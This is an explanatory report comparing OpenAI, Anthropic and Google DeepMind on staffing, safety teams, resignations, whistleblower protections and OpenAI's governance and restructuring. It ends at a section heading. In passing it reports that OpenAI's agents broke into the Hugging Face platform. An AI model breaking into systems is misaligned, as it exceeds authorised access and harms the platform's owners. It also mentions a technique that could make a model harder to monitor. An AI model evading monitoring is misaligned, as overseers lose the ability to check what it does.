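Alphabet does not publish a headcount for Google DeepMind. Press estimates from 2025 put the number at about 6,000. The blogger millicosm calls Google DeepMind several times larger than Anthropic, but that would mean well over 10,000 people, which is hard to reconcile with the press estimates. The count depends partly on whether it includes people elsewhere in Google who work on Gemini.

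OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, while Google DeepMind is headquartered in London and has a large presence in California. DeepMind's founders chose London when nearly all their potential investors were in America. Hassabis spent half his time in California looking for money, which helped persuade him to sell the company.

There is little reliable data on where staff worked before. The Information's chart of 64 senior people at Anthropic includes former OpenAI employees in various departments, but it doesn't cover the other 5,000 or so staff. Pay is better documented. Kabir (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* that Anthropic's staff cost it $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $107,000 per worker each month. About $1.1 billion of this was the accounting cost of share awards. The typical employee therefore has a large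 personal stake in Anthropic's share price, even though the company has a public-benefit mission.

The "Pacing the Frontier" statement is a rough guide to what staff believe about slowing AI development. Its Anthropic signatories equal about 10% of the company's September headcount, and its OpenAI signatories equal about 7% of that company's estimated staff, a smaller gap than the two companies' reputations would suggest. Signatories are not a random sample, though, and some employees may have agreed without signing. The Google count covers the whole company, not just DeepMind, so it doesn't give a useful percentage.

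### How many people work on safety?

Public counts of safety staff are old and incomplete. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune in August 2024 that the company once had about 30 people working on AGI safety and that about 16 were left. Sixteen people would have been about 2% of OpenAI's staff in late 2023, and a smaller share when Kokotajlo spoke. Google DeepMind's safety researchers wrote in the same month that their team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, but did not give its size. There is no comparable count for Anthropic. It probably has the highest share of staff working on safety of the three, because its founders set it up to do safety research, but that is a guess.

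The counts would be hard to compare even if they were recent. Kokotajlo counted people who worked on the dangers of future, very capable systems. A broader count could include those who test models for dangerous abilities, block users who want help with weapons, protect the company's computers from thieves or write policy. A developer that used the broader definition could report a much larger safety team.

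Some work is also both safety research and product development. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training then makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer. Christiano helped develop RLHF as a way to align AI, and OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT helpful enough for the public. An engineer who improves RLHF today could be counted as either safety or product staff.

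Reorganisations also make safety staff harder to count. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people, and moved some of its members to other groups. A count by team name would miss any safety work they continued to do, though a count by job might include it. The amount of computing power each developer uses for safety research would be a useful second measure, but none of the three regularly publishes it.

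### OpenAI as the product company

People often describe OpenAI as product-minded, Google DeepMind as academic and Anthropic as an offshoot of effective altruism.

Altman, Brockman and Taylor all built companies before they worked on AI. OpenAI calls itself a research and deployment company, and argues that releasing products step by step gives society time to adapt and reveals problems it would miss in the laboratory. ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users by August 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra.

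But OpenAI's staff expected little from ChatGPT, its greatest commercial success, when the company released it as a research preview in November 2022. The portrait also makes Anthropic sound less commercial than it is. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and more than 11,900 customers had each brought it at least $100,000 over the previous year. Both are product companies, though OpenAI has the larger consumer business and Anthropic has concentrated on companies and programmers.

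### Google DeepMind as the university department

DeepMind's best-known achievement outside computing is AlphaFold, for which Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. While DeepMind's rivals concentrated on language models, Hassabis also kept people working on weather prediction, automated theorem-proving and new ways of generating video and text. By contrast, the reviewer millicosm notes, every model that Anthropic has released has been a language model. Millicosm also thinks that Hassabis the scientist had no interest in large language models, which looked to him like bigger and bigger bags of tricks, but this is an interpretation of a biography and so is weak evidence of what Hassabis really thought.

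It was more accurate to describe DeepMind as academic before 2023 than it is to describe Google DeepMind that way now. Gemini had more than 950 million monthly users when Pichai announced the change of leadership in August 2026, and the person in charge of Gemini now runs the unit. Pichai presented the reshuffle as a way to speed up progress towards AGI. Even the early DeepMind was not purely academic, since one founder had run a games company and another wanted to improve hospital software.

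OpenAI and Anthropic also have academics. Three of Anthropic's seven founders are physicists, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever had as strong a research record as anyone at DeepMind.

### Anthropic and effective altruism

Effective altruism is a philosophy and social movement that took shape in Britain and the United States around 2010. Its followers use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Many give to cheap, well-tested health programmes in poor countries. Others try to improve the lives of farmed animals or to prevent disasters that could end humanity, including those caused by AI.

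Anthropic had strong early links to the effective altruism movement. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on existential risk, led its first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Another investor was Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main funder of Open Philanthropy, the largest foundation associated with the movement. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and the charity evaluator GiveWell. Anthropic's early trustees included the interim head of Effective Ventures US, an organisation that housed several of the movement's projects, and the head of Evidence Action, which runs health programmes of the kind GiveWell recommends.

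Anthropic's leaders reject the effective altruist label. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term and thought it somewhat outdated. They have reason to keep their distance, since Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's largest donors and an early investor in Anthropic, went to prison for fraud after his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022. People can share most of a movement's concerns without wanting its name, but Amodei's answer understates the connection, given her family and the company's first backers.

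Anthropic's links to effective altruism are now a much smaller part of the company. Anthropic had raised roughly $125 billion before its IPO, mostly from conventional investors, and the 2021 round makes up about 0.1% of that total. Shah, who once worked at GiveWell, is the only early trustee still serving. The newer trustees come from central banking, security policy and physics. None of the five outside directors made a career in effective altruism.

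Anthropic's giving is harder to interpret. It recorded about $2 billion in charges for matching donations in the third quarter of 2026, more than its total staff costs. It has also said it will put 5% of its shares, worth roughly $75 billion at the IPO price, into a Public Benefit Fund. One would expect giving on this scale from people close to effective altruism. But the fund may also support workers who lose their jobs to AI, and effective altruists usually prefer to help much poorer people, whose lives the same money can improve far more.

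OpenAI and DeepMind also have links to the same circles. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind too.

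## Why do staff move between the three, and how much power do they have?

Anthropic gains far more people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind than it loses to them, according to public career information. The evidence on why people move is weaker, because it comes mostly from the few departing staff who explain their reasons and from colleagues who talk to reporters.

### Who goes where

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) used LinkedIn profiles to measure how many employees were still at the same AI company after two years. These employees had joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. SignalFire also compared how often engineers moved in each direction between companies. SignalFire (2026) did not update either measure.

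*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) gives newer figures from Zeki Data, a British company. In August 2026 Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. It left out managers, executives and non-technical staff.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still there after two years (SignalFire) | 67% | 80% | 78% |
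| Engineers lost to Anthropic for each one gained from it (SignalFire) | 8 | – | Nearly 11 |
| Arrivals for each departure (Zeki) | 5.7 in 2025 | 22 in 2025 | About 12 in spring 2023, about 2 in summer 2026 |
| Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 (Zeki) | 97% | 152% | 27% |

Anthropic's lead over DeepMind in retention is too small to mean much. It had only 85 staff at the start of 2023, so its lead of two percentage points amounts to about two people. OpenAI's lower figure is more informative, although it covers an unusually turbulent period in which Altman was dismissed and returned.

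OpenAI's larger staff may explain part of the flow to Anthropic. OpenAI had about 2.6 times as many staff as Anthropic in late 2023. If everyone at both companies had been equally likely to switch, about 2.6 people would have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic for each one who moved the other way, which is a third of SignalFire's ratio.

Fast growth also inflates the number of arrivals for each departure. A company that loses 10% of its staff in a year has 11 arrivals per departure if it doubles in size, but only two if it grows by 10%. After correcting for this with Zeki's average growth rates, Anthropic still appears to lose a much smaller share of its researchers and engineers each year, about 7% compared with about 21% at OpenAI. These estimates are rough because the growth rates and the ratios cover different periods.

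DeepMind still hires two people for each one who leaves. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Specialists in language models and systems that combine text with images or sound made up 19.2% of leavers but 15.6% of joiners. Zeki counts this as a net loss, but at two hires per departure, DeepMind would have hired about 1.6 of these specialists for each one it lost.

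### Resignations from OpenAI

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020 because, according to Dario Amodei, they had a different vision. In a friendly announcement that December, OpenAI said that Amodei and some colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research, a description that proved wrong in the long run. OpenAI did not mention a dispute over safety.

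The next big wave of departures came in 2024. OpenAI had set up its Superalignment team in July 2023, under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI's safety culture had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). He then joined Anthropic, as did John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder.

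Altman said Leike was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do. He and Brockman wrote in a longer reply, *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, that nobody had a proven playbook for reaching AGI and that OpenAI would keep doing safety research on different timescales. They did not really answer Leike's complaint, which was about OpenAI's priorities rather than whether it did any safety research.

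At least seven people who worked on AGI safety left OpenAI between November 2023 and May 2024, according to The Decoder. It cites Vox's reporting that they had lost trust in Altman. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of those who resigned, told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI but not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks, and said the communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not comment.

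More people left in 2026, for a wider range of reasons. In February a researcher resigned over OpenAI's plans to put ads in ChatGPT, which she feared could manipulate users. The same week, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a safety executive who opposed its plans for AI erotica. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure in July, days before the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The timing doesn't show why he left.

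### Google DeepMind's losses in 2026

In June 2026, within a day of each other, Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI and John Jumper left for Anthropic. Shazeer had co-led Gemini and co-invented the Transformer. Jumper had led the work on AlphaFold, and two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him.

DeepMind staff attributed the departures to large offers from rivals, frustration at falling behind and the chance to own shares in a company before it went public (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). These explanations come from colleagues, not from Shazeer or Jumper. Google replied that people often move between technology companies.

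Some researchers also dislike what DeepMind has become. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher review of research papers and a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". This could explain why David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, left to start a company. It is a weaker explanation for Jumper's move, since Anthropic depends at least as much on selling language models.

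Alex Turner resigned from DeepMind's safety team in June after more than two years there, and said that Google's contract with the Pentagon was the trigger. He had spent months arguing against the contract inside the company and had tried to enlist Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, without success.

### Resignations from Anthropic

Anthropic has also lost people over safety. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, resigned in a two-page letter, where he warned that "the world is in peril", as Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports. His concerns went well beyond AI, but he also wrote that people at Anthropic constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He gave no example in the letter of a safety rule that Anthropic had broken.

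Jacob Coxon's resignation in September attracted much more attention. He had been a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, and wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to Huamani (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Anthropic did not immediately comment, but it had recently said it was taking steps to put safety before speed when the two conflict.

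Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he expected the pressure to race to make it cut corners eventually. His testimony is good evidence of what some insiders fear, but it does little to show that Anthropic had already behaved badly.

The people who resigned from the three companies therefore had different complaints. Leike and Kokotajlo criticised OpenAI's priorities and culture, Turner objected to one of Google's customers, and Coxon objected mainly to the race itself. Counting resignations would miss these differences and favour a company whose unhappy employees leave quietly.

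### Money, safety and being in the lead

Money probably explains much of the movement in 2026. Anthropic was about to go public, and someone who joined early enough could expect to make a lot from its shares. But the size of the pay offer cannot explain everything. Amodei refused to match Meta's huge salary offers, according to TechRepublic, and people mostly stayed. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that OpenAI offered more stock-based pay than its competitors and let new employees receive it sooner. Yet OpenAI seems to have lost a larger share of its researchers. Those who left may have expected Anthropic's shares to rise faster.

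Anthropic's recruits can no longer get shares before the company goes public, while OpenAI's still can. If the prospect of a listing was the main reason people moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, that flow should shrink or reverse over the next year.

Safety is the most credible motive when someone gives up money for it. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he kept his shares in OpenAI. Kokotajlo risked losing most of his family's wealth by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Few leavers have visibly given up or risked so much money, and most engineers who change employers never explain why, so these cases are weak evidence about the typical move.

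Burnout and the wish to work at the leading developer are hard to separate as reasons for leaving. By August 2026 Google had missed several release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro, and its models trailed in programming. One engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks out of a feeling that DeepMind had to catch up. An equally tiring job at the company in the lead might have been easier to bear, especially with shares about to become valuable.

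### Letters

Staff have the most power when many of them threaten to leave at once, as OpenAI's did in November 2023 to get Altman back. One person who resigns has much less power. Turner's resignation didn't end the Pentagon contract, and Leike's didn't save the Superalignment team. A resignation also removes a critic from the company and may give a competitor a good researcher.

Staff give up less by signing an open letter, but managers can also ignore it more easily. By October 2026, 394 OpenAI employees, about 9% of the company's estimated workforce, had signed "Pacing the Frontier". But Altman already supported the letter, so it does not show that staff can make him do something he opposes. A letter from more than 580 Google employees was a stronger test of staff power because it opposed the company's Pentagon contract, and Google still had the contract in August.

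Google's staff had more success in 2018, when their backlash against Project Maven, an earlier military contract, led the company to pledge not to build AI for weapons. Google dropped the pledge about seven years later.

Former employees can also appeal to officials with legal power over a company. In 2025 a group of them and outside experts sent a letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block OpenAI's reorganisation, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. The officials allowed it, but only after obtaining 20 concessions. Nobody outside their talks with OpenAI can tell how much the letter influenced the outcome.

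### Contracts and whistleblower law

A non-disparagement clause forbids someone to criticise a company, often for life. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had threatened in its exit documents to take back shares that departing staff had already earned if they refused to sign one. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat. After years of private discomfort had changed nothing, the bad publicity led OpenAI within days to remove the clause from its standard exit documents and release most former employees from it.

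Anthropic had used such clauses too, mainly in severance agreements. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could reveal that they had signed one. He said Anthropic was removing the clauses and would not enforce old ones against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. Anthropic's clauses affected fewer people than OpenAI's, and Anthropic made no similar threat to take back shares, but the practice was still odd for a company that wanted outsiders to trust its safety work.

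Noncompete clauses, which stop people from joining a competitor for a set time, are a bigger obstacle at Google DeepMind. Business Insider reported in 2025 that some DeepMind staff in Britain had clauses lasting up to a year, during which Google kept paying them. California does not enforce such clauses, so a researcher in San Francisco can threaten to join a rival next week, while one in London may not be able to.

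In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (reproduced by VentureBeat). They asked companies to drop non-disparagement clauses that cover risks, set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and not punish people who go public after other channels fail. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws aren't enough because they protect people who report crimes, and many of the dangers of AI are legal. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", though a company hotline doesn't help much with complaints about the people who run the company.

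California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of the gap. It bars frontier developers from punishing safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. Staff can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. But the law covers only employees whose job is to deal with serious safety incidents, and it gives them no general right to share information with journalists or outside researchers.

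### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

This limit matters in the case of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers whose dismissal by OpenAI became public on 1 October 2026. OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose what each researcher had done. According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

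The researchers replied in an open letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Each of them described a different situation:

- Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. The letter says OpenAI was still working out its policies during the investigation and that he tried to follow them.
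- Balesni was working with other companies to preserve monitorability, meaning people's ability to check what a model is doing, for example by reading its written reasoning. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked OpenAI to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it did not. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

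All three deny leaking information for a September article about a technique that could make OpenAI's Astra model harder to monitor. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside evaluators long-term access, to avoid making its models harder to monitor, and to write clear rules for working with outside safety groups.

Both sides could be partly right, since Korbak and Balesni may have broken a confidentiality rule while doing safety work that OpenAI had asked them to do. Wang's case is harder to explain as punishment for talking to outsiders, because the stated reason concerns an internal email account. OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing the specific breaches without the sensitive details. Until it does, other employees have to guess what is allowed, and cautious ones would probably tell evaluators less.

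A similar dispute arose in 2024, when OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had received a formal warning for giving the board a memo about weak security, thezvi reports in *OpenAI #8*. Two disputes don't prove that OpenAI uses its secrecy rules against critics. But even if nobody intends it, strict rules will affect safety researchers more often than most employees, because they have a greater need to discuss confidential problems with other people.

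Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives later wrote to Altman asking him to protect whistleblowers (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Their letter puts political pressure on OpenAI but does not oblige it to act.

### The union drive in London

Employees of the three companies have almost no formal say in how managers run the companies, apart from a staff vote in Anthropic's rules on changing its trust. A group at Google DeepMind's London office is trying to change this through a campaign for union recognition, launched in May 2026. Nolan describes it as the first formal attempt to unionise a frontier AI lab. The Pentagon contract prompted the campaign, but the group had been angry since Google withdrew its weapons pledge.

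Google refused to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's public conciliation service. The two sides disagreed about which employees the union should represent. The union needs majority support within that group, and a wider group could include many people who care less about military work. In August Google said the process was at an early stage and that it would negotiate in good faith.

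If the talks fail, the union can ask a public body, the Central Arbitration Committee, to order Google to recognise it. But compulsory recognition would normally require Google to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays, so Google could still refuse to discuss military contracts.

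## Who controls OpenAI, and has that control worked?

The OpenAI Foundation has formal control of OpenAI because it appoints every director of the business. How well this control works is less clear. The nonprofit's board used its strongest power in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, but it had to take him back within days. Since then, its Safety and Security Committee has twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, apparently without a dispute.

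### The capped-profit company

From 2015 to 2019 OpenAI was a single nonprofit with no shareholders. Donations could not pay for the computing power its researchers wanted, so in 2019 the nonprofit set up a company that could take outside money. The nonprofit kept full control of this company through another entity that managed it. Investors bought a right to some of the profits but got no say in running OpenAI. Even Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no seat on the board.

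OpenAI also limited how much investors could earn. Under the best-known version of the cap, any profit above 100 times an investor's original stake would go to the nonprofit, according to Transformer.

Someone who invested $10 million under this rule could receive at most $1 billion. If their share of the profits came to $3 billion, they would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. If their share came to $400 million, they would keep all of it. OpenAI said in 2019 that it expected to set lower caps for later investors, but it has not disclosed the details, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

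Very few investments return 100 times the money put in, so the cap would have mattered mostly if OpenAI built AGI and earned a large part of the world's income from it. In that case, the nonprofit could also have decided not to sell AGI at all, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board had six members at the time: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three people from outside the company. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Sutskever had lost confidence in Altman. He later testified that he had sent the outsiders a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and setting executives against one another.

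On Friday 17 November these four directors dismissed Altman in a video call and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. They made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. Microsoft found out only shortly before the public did. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned that evening, including Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist.

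On Saturday investors pressed for Altman's return. OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that Altman had been fired over a breakdown in communication, not wrongdoing or a safety problem. According to Sutskever's testimony, the directors discussed a merger over the weekend that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI, but it did not happen.

On Sunday Altman went back to the office to negotiate, but the talks failed. The board then replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team.

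On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The letter said Microsoft had assured the signers that it had jobs for everyone. Sutskever signed it too, and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

Late on Tuesday 21 November OpenAI announced a deal. Altman returned as chief executive, though not yet as a director. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined. Microsoft soon got a non-voting seat, which it gave up the following year.

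### Why the board lost

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but much of OpenAI's value lay in employees who could leave. Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's existing technology and owned the computers that ran it. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, they could have continued much of their work, and the nonprofit would have controlled a company with almost no staff.

Employees also had money at stake. They were about to sell some of their shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Some may have signed the letter out of loyalty and others to protect the sale, and there is no good way to tell how many had each motive.

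The directors made things worse by explaining so little. Staff had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation for which the board gave them no evidence. Toner gave examples only in May 2024, months after she had left the board. She said that the board had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about safety procedures. The board might have kept more support if it had said this on the Friday it fired him, though the directors may have feared a lawsuit.

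Taylor replied to Toner by pointing to an outside review. A committee of the new board had hired the law firm WilmerHale, which went through more than 30,000 documents and finished in March 2024. Stokel-Walker notes that the review found the old board removed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. It also found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

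Those findings don't clear Altman as fully as OpenAI's leaders have suggested. A board can dismiss a chief executive without proving misconduct, and loss of trust is an ordinary reason to do it. Trust also matters for safety, because part-time directors learn about a model's dangers mainly from managers. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers weighed the evidence.

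### The restructuring of 2025

The crisis started OpenAI's effort to change its structure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Investors had seen four directors, three of them with no financial stake in the company, remove the chief executive overnight. OpenAI also wanted much more money, and TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* quotes Altman as writing that it needed hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually need trillions, and that ordinary stock would be simpler. Part of SoftBank's 2025 investment depended on such a restructuring.

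In December 2024, OpenAI first proposed to take the business out of the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder with a programme of charitable work. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were already examining OpenAI's plans, and in May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. It completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The table draws on Not For Private Gain's comparison of the three versions.

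| | 2019 to 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Full control of management | None beyond a minority shareholder's vote | Appoints the directors and can veto safety and security decisions |
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only for safety and security |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly worth $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |
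| Nonprofit's say over AGI | AGI reserved for the nonprofit to govern | None | Only its general powers over directors and safety |

The nonprofit gave up its claim to all profits above the caps in return for a much bigger share of the profits below them. Whether this was a good trade depends on how much profit OpenAI makes. Suppose the caps of all the investors and employees added up to $1 trillion. The nonprofit would have received everything beyond that under the old rules, but now receives 26% of the total. If we ignore its right to extra shares and any later dilution, it does better under the new rules until total profits reach about $1.35 trillion. Beyond that point, it receives 74 cents less of each additional dollar than it would have before. Because OpenAI has not disclosed the caps, outsiders cannot calculate the actual break-even point.

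The right to extra shares, called a warrant, makes up for some of this loss. It pays out if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. A tenfold rise from the October 2025 price would make the shares that existed in that month worth about $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution would be better for the public.

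### Who owns the business now

New investment since the restructuring has reduced earlier shareholders' percentages. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that its latest funding round made the Foundation's stake worth over $180 billion. That is at least 21.4% of the company, which was valued at $840 billion including the new money. The upper estimates for the Foundation's and Microsoft's stakes assume that only the $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank diluted them.

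| Owner | October 2025 | Estimate for late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27% | 22–24% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | 21–23% |
| SoftBank | Part of the remaining 47% | About 13% |
| Amazon | None | Roughly 5% |
| Employees and other investors | The rest of the 47% | About 35–39% |

The figure for Amazon comes from a July Financial Times report, as relayed in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. It is a little lower than expected, since $50 billion would buy about 6% at the February price.

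The Foundation has become the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It started 2025 with about $14 million. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI has been seeking, the Foundation's shares would be worth roughly $275 billion.

Nearly all of this wealth is in OpenAI shares, so if the Foundation halts an important model, it could reduce its own endowment by billions of dollars. Even directors who serve only the Foundation have this conflict, because a smaller endowment means less money for medical research and the charity's other causes.

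### What the attorneys general obtained

The California Department of Justice (2025) published the memorandum that OpenAI signed the day before the restructuring closed. Delaware obtained nearly the same terms. The most important terms concern the power to appoint directors, the directors' duties on safety, and the Safety and Security Committee.

The Foundation holds a special class of OpenAI Group stock, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the right to remove them. Anthropic's non-voting shares have the same name but are unrelated. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up its Class N stock. OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, to merge or sell the company, or, with an exception for acquisitions, to create new shares that vote on directors.

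According to Not For Private Gain, other shareholders can remove directors only through a two-thirds vote of OpenAI Group's shareholders, and they may not remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the Foundation owns 22.6% of the shares and votes against a removal, about 86% of the other shares would have to vote for it. That would be very hard to achieve, though the required percentage falls as the Foundation's stake shrinks. The Foundation would also choose the replacement.

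On safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests, presumably including the Foundation's own. This is much stricter than the balancing duty that directors of a public benefit corporation usually have. A director who votes to release a dangerous model for the money breaks this rule. Directors also have little to fear from a shareholder lawsuit if they vote to hold back a profitable model for safety reasons.

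The memorandum doesn't define which issues count as safety and security. A decision to release a model clearly counts, but it is less clear whether the rule covers lobbying against a safety law, selling models to the Pentagon or shortening testing to meet a launch date. OpenAI has not said how it interprets the phrase.

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and its chair cannot be a director of the business. The committee can demand changes to make a model safer and can halt a release, even if the model passes the tests in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI also promised to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Neither this contract nor the 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's powers is public.

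The attorneys general can monitor all this. California's officials are entitled to meet OpenAI's executives every quarter and directors from the Foundation twice a year. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or gives up its right to appoint directors. The notice gives officials time to go to court, but not the power to veto the decision themselves. After investigating for a year and a half, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the concessions would ensure that safety came first and charitable assets served their purpose.

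Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen disagreed, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The November 2023 dismissal is arguably a counterexample, but it offers OpenAI little support because the directors who attempted it lost their seats.

### Musk's lawsuit

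Elon Musk, who had donated about $38 million to OpenAI in its early years, tried to undo the conversion in court. In his 2024 lawsuit he claimed that Altman and Brockman had taken the money for a charity and then turned the charity into a business that enriched insiders. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted this finding. Musk said he would appeal.

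OpenAI won, but the verdict didn't settle whether the company had betrayed its charitable purpose, because the jury decided the case on timing. The restructuring stood, and the attorneys general are still best placed to enforce its terms.

The trial also revealed much about how OpenAI works, including its leaders' financial interests. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the restructuring, lists several. Altman has more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. He, Brockman and D'Angelo all own shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which won a $20 billion contract from OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, a software company that partners with OpenAI.

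These interests make it harder to rely on the rule that most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, especially since the memorandum lets the board itself decide whether a director's outside interests are a problem. Not For Private Gain accepts that Altman is the only manager on the board, but argues that most directors have business ties that could affect their judgment. Such interests don't show that OpenAI made bad deals, since Cerebras makes specialised AI chips and OpenAI needs computing power from almost anyone who can supply it.

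### The Safety and Security Committee's record

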